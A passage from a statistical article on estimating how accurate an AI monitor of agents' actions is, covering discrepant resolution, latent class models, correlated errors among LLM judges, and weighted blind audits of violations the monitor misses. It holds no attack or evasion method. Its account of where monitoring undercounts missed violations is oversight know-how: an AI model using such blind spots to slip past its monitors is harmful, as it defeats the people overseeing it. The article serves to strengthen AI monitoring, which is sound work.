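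For the copying reviewer, the same calculation gives about 31 shared misses and 73 shared false flags, but the true numbers are 1,360 and 5,890. The sensitivity estimate changes only slightly, from 95.6% to 95.4%. In the FDA's example, the calculation would predict almost no shared errors, but there were seven. The expert's verdicts on the disagreements don't test the independence assumption, because the evidence against it is in the cases the expert didn't examine.

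### A form of verification bias

Verification bias arises when evaluators check only some cases against the reference standard and their choice of cases depends on the results being evaluated. In the simplest version, which is common wherever people investigate alarms, they check only the flagged cases. If the expert examined all 17,500 of the monitor's flags and assumed that everything else was harmless, they would find 8,000 violations. The monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 100%, because the 2,000 violations it missed would count as harmless actions correctly cleared.

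In discrepant resolution, whether a case goes to the expert depends on both the monitor's result and the reviewer's, instead of the monitor's alone. The expert sees only those of the monitor's clearances that the reviewer overrode. A reviewer who copies the monitor overrides fewer of its wrong clearances, so the procedure comes closer to checking only the monitor's flags, even though it feels safer because the expert sees some clearances.

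Kohn, Carpenter and Newman distinguish two biases in studies of diagnostic tests: partial verification, where some cases never get the reference standard, and differential verification, where some cases get a different one. Suppose a hospital sends patients with a positive blood test for a clot to have an ultrasound scan, and asks the others to come back in three months. If a patient who tested negative has a clot that dissolves before the return visit, it never counts as a miss, so the blood test looks more sensitive than it is.

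Discrepant resolution has elements of both. Only some cases reach the expert, and the analyst labels the rest by a much weaker standard, the agreement of the two judges. The method looks complete because every case gets a "true" label and the analyst can fill in the whole table. If the analyst left the concordant cases blank, as the FDA does when it presents a resolver's results, readers would see that the expert had checked only nine of the 220 people.

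Evaluators can often correct for partial verification by giving more weight to the kinds of case they checked less often, but only if they checked some of each kind. In discrepant resolution the expert examines no concordant cases, so this correction can't be used. It would be enough for the expert to examine a random sample of them as well, and Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to combine such a sample with the resolved disagreements.

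### Correcting an answer key

The same procedure can arise when people correct an AI benchmark. A natural way to find mistakes in the answer key is to run a strong model on the questions and have experts review those where its answer differs from the key. The key then takes the reviewer's place, and the experts don't examine the questions where the model and key agree.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model answers 900 questions correctly. On the 50 with a wrong key, it gives the right answer to 35, a different wrong answer to five, and the same wrong answer as the key to ten, perhaps because both answers come from the same widely copied web page. Before correction, the model scores 87.5%. Experts then review every disagreement and repair 40 entries in the key, but they never see the ten shared mistakes, which still count as correct. The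 score rises to 91.0%, one point above the model's true accuracy of 90%.

The repaired key is better than the old one, but an error of one point becomes a problem when someone uses the key to compare models. Suppose a second model also answers 900 questions correctly, including nine of the ten on which the key is still wrong. On the tenth, it gives a wrong answer different from the key's, so it scores 89.1%. The two models are equally accurate, but the one whose answers determined which questions the experts reviewed leads by almost two points. Each model would have an advantage on a key corrected with its own help, as did the parsers that Berzak and colleagues tested.

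Reviewing every question on which either model disagrees with the key would remove this advantage. It still wouldn't find the mistakes that both models share with the key, and models trained on similar text may have many mistakes in common. To find those, the experts would also have to review some questions on which both models agree with the key.

### What the disagreements can settle

Expert review of disagreements is still a good way to find out which of the two judges is usually right when they differ. In the FDA's example it was the new test, by eight to one. The cases where the judges agree don't affect this comparison, because in those they are either both right or both wrong.

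For the same reason, the expert's verdicts show exactly how many more cases one judge got right than the other. The new test was right about seven more of the 220 people than the older method, no matter how often both were wrong together. The verdicts don't show how large that advantage is relative to the errors each test makes. The older method made eight times as many mistakes as the new test among the disagreements, but about twice as many across all 220 people (15 against eight).

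The result also does not carry over to a different population. The FDA considers a group with four times as many healthy people. If both tests were as accurate as before among healthy people and among people with the condition, the new test's lead in overall accuracy would shrink from 3.2 percentage points to 2.2.

An organisation that employs human reviewers can use this to find out whether review improves accuracy. If the reviewer's verdict is final, the disagreements are the cases where review changed the outcome. In the running example at 60% copying, the expert would find that 4,250 of the 8,500 changes corrected the monitor and 4,250 introduced a new mistake. The organisation would learn that review had not changed the number of correct decisions, without needing to know the copying rate or the accuracy of either judge. If instead 6,000 of the changes had been right and 2,500 wrong,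 review would have raised overall accuracy by 1.75 percentage points.

Overall accuracy weights a missed violation and a needless block equally, so it makes sense to count the flags the reviewer added separately from those the reviewer overturned. The reviewer added 4,250 flags, which caught 640 violations and blocked 3,610 harmless actions. The reviewer also overturned 4,250 flags, which released 3,610 harmless actions and let 640 violations through.

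These conclusions depend on the expert being right. The earlier verdicts could influence the expert too, so the organisation should first remove both verdicts from the case file. An expert who receives only disputed cases would still know that each one is contentious, but mixing in some undisputed cases would hide this.

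## Latent class analysis: estimating error rates without a known truth

Discrepant resolution needs an expert who is always right, and few organisations have one. Suppose the expert instead catches 90% of violations and clears 98% of harmless actions, and judges every action without seeing the monitor's verdict or the reviewer's. (The expert could also judge only a random sample of actions, which would add some sampling error.) This expert is better than the monitor, but we can't treat their verdicts as the truth, because 3,800 of the 12,800 actions they flag are harmless.

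Latent class analysis estimates every judge's error rates, including the expert's, from the pattern of their answers, without anyone having to supply the truth. It treats the truth of each case as a hidden, or latent, category. The estimates are sound when the judges err independently, but when one judge copies another, the estimates can be so wrong that the most accurate judge appears to be the least accurate.

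### How answers can reveal a hidden truth

If three judges' errors are independent given the truth, their answers are correlated only through the truth. Two accurate judges will often flag the same actions, while a judge who guesses will agree with the others only by chance. The correlation between two judges' answers therefore depends on how accurate both judges are. Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to work out how accurate each judge is.

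To see this in symbols, let π be the prevalence, $a_i$ the share of violations that judge *i* flags (sensitivity) and $b_i$ the share of harmless actions that judge *i* flags (1 minus specificity). Judge *i* flags a share $p_i$ of all actions, and judges *i* and *j* both flag a share $p_{ij}$:

$$p_i = \pi a_i + (1-\pi)b_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \pi a_i a_j + (1-\pi) b_i b_j.$$

The second equation holds only if errors are independent. The covariance of the two judges, $C_{ij} = p_{ij} - p_i p_j$, is how much more often they both flag an action than unrelated judges would. Substituting and simplifying gives

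$$C_{ij} = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_i J_j, \qquad J_i = a_i - b_i = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who flags harmless actions as often as violations. It is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 for the monitor and 0.88 for the expert.

Nobody can observe π or *J*, but they cancel when we compare two judges by their covariance with a third. Using the reviewer (R) to compare the expert (E) with the AI monitor (A),

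$$\frac{J_E}{J_A} = \frac{C_{RE}}{C_{RA}}.$$

With the blind reviewer, the covariances are 0.0314 and 0.0267. Their ratio is 1.17, which is also 0.88/0.75. We can therefore correctly calculate from the log how much better the expert is than the monitor, even though nobody knows the truth about any case.

Getting from ratios to error rates requires the prevalence. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived a formula for it. Take each judge's answer (1 for a flag, 0 for a clearance), subtract that judge's flagging rate, multiply the three results for each case, and let *T* be the average over all cases. Then

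$$\frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}} = \frac{T}{\sqrt{C_{12}\,C_{13}\,C_{23}}}.$$

Pepe and Janes had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on this ratio. One explanation may be that the left side is the skewness of the hidden truth, a measure of how lopsided it is. When violations are rare, the truth is mostly zeros with a few ones, and judges whose answers tend to match it give answers that are jointly lopsided in the same way.

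Once π is known, the covariances give each *J*, and the error rates follow from $a_i = p_i + (1-\pi)J_i$ and $b_i = p_i - \pi J_i$. With the blind reviewer, these formulas return exactly the values we started from. Swapping the labels "violation" and "harmless" throughout still fits the answers equally well, so the analyst has to assume that the judges are better than chance.

### How many judges it takes

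When $R$ judges each answer yes or no, their answers supply $2^R - 1$ free counts. The $2R + 1$ unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates per judge. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) compares the number of free counts with the number of unknowns.

| Judges | Counts free to vary | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
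| 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 |

Two judges are too few unless the analyst adds assumptions. Three are just enough, but the estimates use every count, leaving none to test whether errors are independent. Four leave six counts for that test.

### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The formulas above cover three judges who answer yes or no. For larger panels and more categories, analysts mostly use a procedure from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). The paper's example is five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure works as follows.

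1. Give each case a starting probability of being a violation, such as the share of judges who flagged it.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a case. An action with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a violation and 0.3 of a harmless action. Calculate the prevalence and each judge's sensitivity and specificity from the fractional counts.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate each case's probability.
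4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 is Bayes' rule. If $P_j(y_j \mid \cdot)$ is the estimated probability that judge *j* would give the answer they gave, the new probability of a violation is

$$q = \frac{\pi \prod_j P_j(y_j \mid \text{violation})}{\pi \prod_j P_j(y_j \mid \text{violation}) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P_j(y_j \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

Accurate judges therefore count for more than inaccurate ones, an advantage over a simple majority vote. But the multiplication is valid only if the judges err independently. When two judges share their mistakes, the multiplication treats their shared answer as two independent pieces of evidence and moves *q* too far towards it. Both judges then look more accurate in the next round of step 2, which gives them still more weight in step 3.

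Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure", but the best-fitting estimates it finds can still be unreliable. Walter and Irwig counted 63 unknowns in the anaesthetists' case and expected the estimates to be unstable except in very large samples. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that the procedure also often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. Their software avoids this with a Bayesian version, which starts from a weak assumption that raters are right about 60% of the time.

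Researchers now run the procedure on panels of AI judges. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it to measure how uncertain a panel of language models is about each item, and assumes that the models make errors independently.

### Two tests in two populations

Two judges can be enough to estimate error rates if they judge two groups of cases with different prevalence. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that each group supplies three free counts, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: four error rates and two prevalences. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the assumptions: prevalence must differ between the groups, each judge must be equally accurate in both, and the judges' errors must be independent.

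Suppose that 50,000 of the agents' actions affect live systems and 14% of these are violations, while 2% of the other 150,000 are. The monitor flags 15.5% of the first group and 6.5% of the second, a difference of 9.0 points. The expert flags 14.3% and 3.8%, a difference of 10.6 points. If each judge is as accurate in one group as in the other, each difference equals that judge's *J* times the change in prevalence. Dividing the expert's difference by the monitor's gives 1.17 again. The covariance between the two judges within each group supplies the two remaining equations, which allow an exact solution without using the reviewer's judgments.

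Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine test. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in a group from a school district in the southern United States and 71.7% in a group from a sanatorium in Missouri. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the tine test 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% respectively, so the estimates were close, at least for missed cases.

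The method is less convincing when two raters rely on the same evidence. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, discusses an application to 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s, in which both the judge and the jury reported a verdict. The two crimes served as the two populations. The estimated rate of acquitting guilty defendants was 19% for juries and 1% for judges. But judge and jury heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar could have misled both. The data also provided very little information about wrongful convictions. The estimated rate for judges was zero, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

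The method also makes the strong assumption that accuracy is equal in both groups. If the monitor caught 90% of violations on live systems but only 70% elsewhere, the method would estimate its sensitivity at 93%, which is higher than the true figure in either group.

### What copying does to the estimates

Now replace the blind reviewer with the one who copies the monitor in 60% of cases. The reviewer's error rates stay the same, and so does their covariance with the expert, because the expert saw neither verdict. Only the covariance between the reviewer and the monitor changes, from 0.0267 to 0.0586. The estimated ratio of the expert's *J* to the monitor's becomes

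$$\frac{0.0314}{0.0586} \approx 0.54,$$

when the true ratio is 1.17. In the formula, copying has the same effect as competence. If errors are independent, the monitor and the reviewer can agree so closely only because both follow the truth closely, and the expert, who often disagrees with both, must be the one who doesn't. The full solution is as follows.

| | True value | Estimate when the reviewer copies in 60% of cases |
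|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 92.3% |
| Monitor's specificity | 95% | 98.3% |
| Reviewer's sensitivity | 80% | 92.3% |
| Reviewer's specificity | 95% | 98.3% |
| Expert's sensitivity | 90% | 51.1% |
| Expert's specificity | 98% | 97.4% |

The estimates understate the accuracy of the expert, the only judge who copied nobody. A copying rate above 9% is enough to reverse the ranking and place the expert below the monitor.

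The model's probabilities for individual actions are also wrong. The monitor and the reviewer both flag 6,508 actions that the expert clears. The model gives each of these a 99% probability of being a violation, but only 11% of them are. The expert alone flags another 4,762 actions. The model gives each of these a 1% probability, but 26% are violations. An organisation that used these probabilities to settle disputes would nearly always overrule the expert, who is its best judge.

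The analyst would see nothing wrong in the output. The model's seven unknowns can reproduce the seven free counts, so the wrong solution fits the data perfectly. Pepe and Janes stress that with three judges, nobody can use the answers alone to test whether the judges' errors are independent.

Dropping the expert and using two populations doesn't help. Applying Hui and Walter's method to the monitor and the copying reviewer gives the same wrong error rates, 92.3% and 98.3%, for both.

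### Tests against a known truth

Pepe and Janes had data on 666 people who took three hearing tests and whose true condition was known. They first ran the analysis as if that condition were unknown.

| Hearing test | Sensitivity: estimated | True | Specificity: estimated | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 87% | 60% |
| 2 | 76% | 63% | 87% | 64% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 69% | 46% |

The tests were much less accurate than the analysis suggested. Their true *J* values were between 0.21 and 0.27, but the estimates were between 0.59 and 0.71. Among people who tested positive on all three, the estimated probability of impairment was 99%, but only 63% were impaired. The tests tended to be wrong about the same people, and the analysis counted these shared errors as correct results.

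Spencer describes a similar result from a survey of 954 University of Maryland graduates. Researchers asked about bad grades in three differently worded questions, then checked the answers against the university's records. For two of the questions, the model estimated that 1% to 2% of graduates with a D or an F had denied it, but the records showed that 25% to 26% had. People who conceal a bad grade tend to do so each time they are asked, which makes their false answers hard to distinguish from true ones.

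In both examples, nearly all the estimated error rates were too low. Spencer cites a theorem by John Uebersax that explains why this is common. The model fits whatever hidden category best accounts for the judges' answers, so those answers match that category better than they match the truth. But the theorem has conditions, and copying by one judge can violate them, which is why the model overestimates the expert's miss rate in the running example.

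Walter and Irwig noticed this second danger in a study of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked with asbestos. The second of three experienced readers appeared to miss 36% of pleural thickening cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two. They pointed out that this reader might be worse, might use different criteria, or might only look worse because the other two shared errors. The counts from three readers fit all of these explanations.

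Pepe and Janes concluded that the estimators have meaning only inside the independence model, and advised strongly against using the method with three tests. The later journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), states that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails, but its advice is a little less strict. In it, Pepe and Janes ask researchers to justify their assumptions from a clear definition of the disease and from knowledge of how the tests work.

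Users of the method reply that the assumption of independent errors can sometimes be justified. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares ways of reading one position in a gene, looked for correlated errors between laboratories and between methods and found no convincing evidence of any. Laboratory errors may well be close to independent, but it is much harder to argue that a reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's when the reviewer has the monitor's answer on screen. Yet *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard*, a review of 64 studies, found that most relied on the assumption.

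### Can a model allow for shared errors?

With four or more judges, an analyst can drop the assumption of independence and estimate the dependence as well. Suppose the organisation adds a second blind expert who is as good as the first and errs independently. If all four judges were independent, multiplying the covariance of the monitor and the reviewer by the covariance of the two experts would give the same product as pairing the judges any other way. Here that product is 0.00216 and the other two are each 0.00098, so the analyst can now see that the independence model is wrong.

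But the counts don't show where it is wrong. Assuming that the monitor and the reviewer share errors reproduces all 16 counts exactly, and so does assuming that the two experts share errors.

| | If the monitor and reviewer share errors | If the two experts share errors |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5.0% | 7.7% |
| Monitor's sensitivity | 80% | 92.3% |
| Each expert's sensitivity | 90% | 51.1% |

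More data of the same kind would never settle this. The analyst has to know how the judges worked, in this case that the reviewer saw the monitor's verdict and the experts did not.

*A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that the problem is general. Different models of dependence give different error rates, and the data can almost never be used to tell which model is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review concerned with tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, adds that the models are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and few studies have as many as ten.

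The most common models of dependence use random effects. Each case gets a hidden score, usually drawn from a bell curve, that raises or lowers each judge's chance of flagging it. The score might represent how severe a disease is or how blatant a violation is. These models suit judges who find the same cases hard. They describe copying less well, because copying links one particular judge to another on easy and hard cases alike.

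*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) tested such models on simulated datasets of 500 patients, with results from four similar blood tests and one independent bacterial culture. When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients, the model that assumed independence underestimated the specificity of the culture, the only test that didn't share errors with another. The same problem affects the expert in the running example, but more severely. Allowing for dependence reduced the bias, and it reduced precision only slightly even when there was no dependence, so the researchers recommend always allowing for it.

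That advice is sensible, but the simulation made the task easier than usual because its models already assumed, correctly, that the culture was independent of the four blood tests. Bayesian versions of these models let analysts express such knowledge as a range of plausible values, for example by giving more probability to high specificities. But when the data can't distinguish between two models, the results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* therefore suggests that researchers should ideally decide beforehand which tests are dependent, based on how the tests work.

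True labels for a few cases can show which judges share errors when the model can't. In the four-judge example, the monitor and the reviewer both flag about 5,730 actions that both experts clear. If the monitor and reviewer share errors, 1% of these actions are violations, and if the experts do, 99% are. Thoroughly investigating ten of these actions would show which pair does. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd similarly found in a follow-up paper that a true label for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

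### Asking the same model ten times

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers often ask it several times and treat each answer as if it came from a separate judge. This looks like an easy way to get the three or more judges that latent class analysis needs. Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether repeated answers behave like separate judges.

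Seven open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, judged whether proposed answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. People had already labelled every item as correct or incorrect.

The repeated judgments were strongly correlated even among items with the same true label. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of the same item, *N* ratings carry as much information as

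$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. On the 150 items that were evenly split between correct and incorrect answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Asking more often hardly helps, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed 1/ρ however large *N* becomes. For the most consistent model under the standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise it from 1.116 to 1.123.

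A standard latent class model treats the ten ratings as independent. Independent judges who often erred would often disagree, so when an AI model gives the same answer nearly every time, the analysis attributes that consistency to accuracy. Zhang and Martinez fitted the latent class model in 42 settings (seven AI models, three prompts and two sets of items). It underestimated the sum of the two error rates in all 42, typically by 31 percentage points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers that the AI model accepts never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

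They then tried a beta-binomial model, which lets each item have its own chance of acceptance and adds ρ as another unknown. It needs at least five ratings per item instead of three. On the evenly split items, its intervals for the same error rate contained the right value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were twelve times as wide, at 53 percentage points on average. We can learn little about a judge's accuracy from an interval that wide, but the width fairly reflects how little information the ten ratings contained.

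On the harder set of items, the intervals were right in only 12 of 21 settings. In most of the failures, the judge accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. Its *J* was therefore zero or negative, which violated the assumption that judges beat chance. Strong correlation also caused large errors. In simulations with ρ at 0.90 and ten ratings per item, even the beta-binomial model underestimated a total error rate of 25 points by nearly 19 points.

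Where *J* was positive, labelling 10% of items with the truth cut the average error in the estimated prevalence from 12.2 percentage points to 2.7. Zhang and Martinez note that they chose the labelled items to match the true mix of right and wrong answers, so a simple random sample would do less well. The labels did not improve the classification of the remaining items, because knowing the truth about one item adds no evidence about another.

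Using different models gives only a little more independence than repeating one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the same kind of formula to nine language-model judges and found that they were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) attributes such dependence to shared training data, model families and later training. For the same reason, *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* drops the independence assumption. Without it, Dawid and Skene's approach no longer works, and the data give only ranges like those described earlier.

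### Designs that make the method defensible

The influenced reviewer shouldn't be in the same analysis as the monitor unless the model allows for copying. An organisation can still estimate the error rates of both by pairing each separately with a blind expert. In the running example, Hui and Walter's method recovers the monitor's error rates from one pairing and the reviewer's from the other, whatever the copying rate. The method requires the two groups of actions to differ clearly in prevalence and be similar in difficulty.

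Blind judges should also rely on different evidence where possible. For example, one could read the agent's log while another inspects the files it changed. Otherwise, the mistakes they share would bias the estimated error rates, just as copying does.

A fourth judge makes it possible to detect a problem with the model, and a small set of cases with established truth helps to identify it. Zhang and Martinez also suggest using such a set to estimate each judge's *J* before relying on a model without labels. In their data, individual classifications became unreliable when *J* fell below about 0.2. The analyst should fit several plausible forms of dependence and publish the estimates from each, including both figures if the monitor's estimated sensitivity is 80% under one form and 92% under another.

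If the organisation can establish the truth for a random sample of cases, it may not need latent class analysis to measure the monitor. Zhang and Martinez recommend methods based on such a sample for estimating a rate across the whole population, because those methods depend on how the sample was drawn rather than on how the judges err. They consider latent class models useful when someone also wants a probability for each case or the error rates of every judge.

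## Blind audits and the corrections built on them

An organisation that can establish the truth for a random sample of actions can measure the monitor's accuracy without assuming anything about how its errors relate to the reviewer's. In a blind audit, the best-qualified person available judges a random sample from all four cells of the log without knowing what the monitor or the reviewer decided. The sample has to include cases where the two agreed, because those cases contain all the errors they share. Thorough investigation is expensive, so the organisation has to decide how many cases to check in each cell.

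### From a sample to the whole log

The audit has five steps.

1. Sort every case in the log into the four cells and count them.
2. Draw a random sample from each cell. The samples can differ in size.
3. Mix the samples into one queue, and remove the monitor's output, the reviewer's verdict and anything that would give them away, such as a notice that the system blocked the action.
4. Have the auditor investigate each case and record a verdict.
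5. Only then look up which cell each case came from, and weight each cell's results by its true size.

The calculations below assume that the auditor is always right, which no real auditor is. If cell *h* contains $N_h$ cases, and the auditor checks $n_h$ of them and finds $x_h$ violations, the estimated number of violations in the cell is

$$\hat V_h = N_h \times \frac{x_h}{n_h}.$$

The monitor's estimated sensitivity is the total for the two cells it flagged, divided by the total for all four:

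$$\widehat{\text{sensitivity}} = \frac{\hat V_{\text{both flag}}+\hat V_{\text{AI only}}}{\hat V_{\text{both flag}}+\hat V_{\text{AI only}}+\hat V_{\text{reviewer only}}+\hat V_{\text{both clear}}}.$$

Specificity works the same way with harmless actions. The table shows a typical result for the reviewer who copies 60% of the time, if the organisation can make 3,500 checks and uses 2,000 of them on the largest cell.

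| Cell | Cases in the log | Cases checked | Violations found | Estimated violations in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 13,250 | 500 | 278 | 7,367 |
| AI only flags | 4,250 | 500 | 75 | 638 |
| Reviewer only flags | 4,250 | 500 | 75 | 638 |
| Both clear | 178,250 | 2,000 | 15 | 1,337 |

The monitor flagged about 8,000 of an estimated 9,980 violations, so its estimated sensitivity is 80.2%. Its specificity, estimated the same way, is 95.0%. The true values are 80% and 95%. Without the weights, the specificity estimated from the 3,500 audited cases would be 79%, because the audit deliberately includes far more flagged actions than a random sample of that size would.

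This calculation doesn't use the copying rate. It uses the reviewer's verdicts only to help sort the cases, and they can do that even if the monitor influenced them. In this sample, the audit also correctly estimates the reviewer's catch rate at 37%.

Lawyers already use this design. In large lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents the other requests, and software often decides which documents a lawyer will read. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (Gilbert, 2018), a US magistrate judge ordered the parties to check the result with a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the review had marked as relevant, 500 that a human reviewer had marked as irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them. A lawyer who knew the case would judge all 3,000 in one batch, with no sign of where each came from or how anyone had coded it. The parties would then weight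 each group by its size to estimate recall, also called sensitivity.

Gilbert's order treats a recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as decisive, because it also matters whether the missed documents are important or merely duplicates. For the same reason, an organisation auditing a monitor should read the violations it finds in the both-cleared cell as well as count them. The order also assumes that the collection was complete before sampling began, and an audit of a monitor can't find violations that were never logged.

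In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) audited automatic evaluators of AI agents in a similar way. The agents handled 2,160 simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. Im sampled 120 of these requests, partly according to how the evaluators had agreed or disagreed, and two annotators judged each one without seeing any evaluator's verdict. In the weighted results, a language model that had read the transcripts was right about whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 58% of cases. It wrongly passed 40% of all requests and wrongly failed 2%. With only 120 cases, the 95% interval for the 58% figure runs from 48% to 69%.

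Mixing the samples into one queue also helps by making violations less rare for the auditor. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people's labels become biased when the thing they are looking for is rare, and that collecting several labels for each case doesn't always solve the problem. An auditor who received only both-cleared cases would find a violation in fewer than one in 100, whereas about one case in eight in the mixed queue is a violation.

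### The same correction in medicine

The weighting comes from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, who used it in 1983 to correct for verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the method with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

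Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients with normal scans, so the correction scales the five missed cancers up to 50, and the 50 detected cancers up to about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had a biopsy are as likely to have the disease as those who didn't. Doctors often break this assumption by ordering a biopsy because of symptoms missing from the data. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which deals with breast cancer diagnosis, therefore bases its correction on imaging and clinical information as well as the test result. A blind audit avoids this problem because its cases are chosen at random. It would lose that advantage if reviewers could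 nominate cases.

Begg and Greenes's original correction applies to a single test. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes versions for two and three tests, in which the chance of verification can depend on the combination of results. When the two tests are a monitor and a reviewer, the four cells are the possible combinations of their results.

Hawkins and colleagues arrived at the same design by adding a random sample of concordant cases to discrepant resolution, an idea they credit to a 1998 FDA document by K. Meier. In their hypothetical example, two tests classify 3,000 specimens, and a perfect resolver examines 200 from each of the four combinations of results. The new test's sensitivity is 90% when measured against the old test and 95.6% after the correction. The design needs 800 resolver tests, and they calculate that a simple random sample would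 need about 1,450 for the same precision.

Savings that large depend on positives being common, and about two-thirds of the specimens in this example are positive. For estimating the monitor's sensitivity, the 3,500 checks are only as informative as about 3,800 from a simple random sample.

### Why the largest cell limits precision

Let *A* be the number of violations the monitor flagged and *B* the number it missed. The standard error (SE) of its estimated sensitivity, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is approximately

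$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{B^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat A)+A^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat B)}}{(A+B)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_h)=\frac{N_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h},$$

where $p_h$ is the share of violations in cell *h*, and the variance of $\hat A$ or $\hat B$ is the sum over its two cells. For the audit above, this gives 2.9 percentage points. The both-cleared cell accounts for 92% of the variance, even though it received more than half of the checks.

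Each violation the auditor finds in that cell stands for 89 in the log, compared with 27 in the both-flagged cell. The auditor expects to find about 15 there but could easily find 11 or 19 by chance, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 83% or 77%. Cronin and Vickers show that the estimate can vary far more when there are only a few missed cases. In their screening example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if the 40 biopsies after a normal scan find five cancers, 77% if they find two and 100% if they find none. In one published study of a cervical cancer test, the corrected sensitivity was 100%, but they calculate that one missed cancer would have lowered it to 70%.

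The organisation can allocate its checks differently. The next table gives the standard error of three estimates, in percentage points, for five ways of allocating 3,500 checks.

| Allocation | Monitor's sensitivity | Monitor's specificity | Reviewer's catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no weighting | 3.0 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| Simple random sample, weighted by cell | 2.8 | 0.23 | 2.1 |
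| 500 from each smaller cell, 2,000 from the largest | 2.9 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| 875 from each cell | 4.2 | 0.12 | 1.9 |
| Best allocation for sensitivity | 2.6 | 0.21 | 1.9 |

Sampling the smaller cells more heavily barely improves the estimate of sensitivity, and a simple random sample with weights does slightly better. The heavier sampling is worthwhile because it more than halves the standard errors for specificity and the catch rate compared with an unweighted random sample. Splitting the checks equally between cells is a bad choice when missed violations matter.

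The best allocation for sensitivity puts about 2,850 of the 3,500 checks in the both-cleared cell. The ideal number of checks for a cell is proportional to its size times the variability of the truth within it, with an extra factor for how strongly the cell affects the estimate. Nobody knows the variability beforehand, so the two-stage audit in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* estimates it from ten cases in each group and then allocates the remaining checks. Pooling the two stages afterwards can introduce bias, because the results of the first determined the size of the second. The estimate instead adds the errors counted in the first stage to a projection for the cases that stage left out.

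Even with the best allocation, reducing the standard error to one point would take more than 20,000 checks. Dividing the both-cleared cell further often reduces the error with fewer checks. If the monitor also gives each action a suspicion score, and the top tenth of the cell by score contains 70% of its missed violations, then splitting the same 2,000 checks well between that tenth and the rest reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.3. The scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the random draws and the weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the scores are useless, though useless scores wouldn't reduce the standard error.

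### When the audit finds no errors

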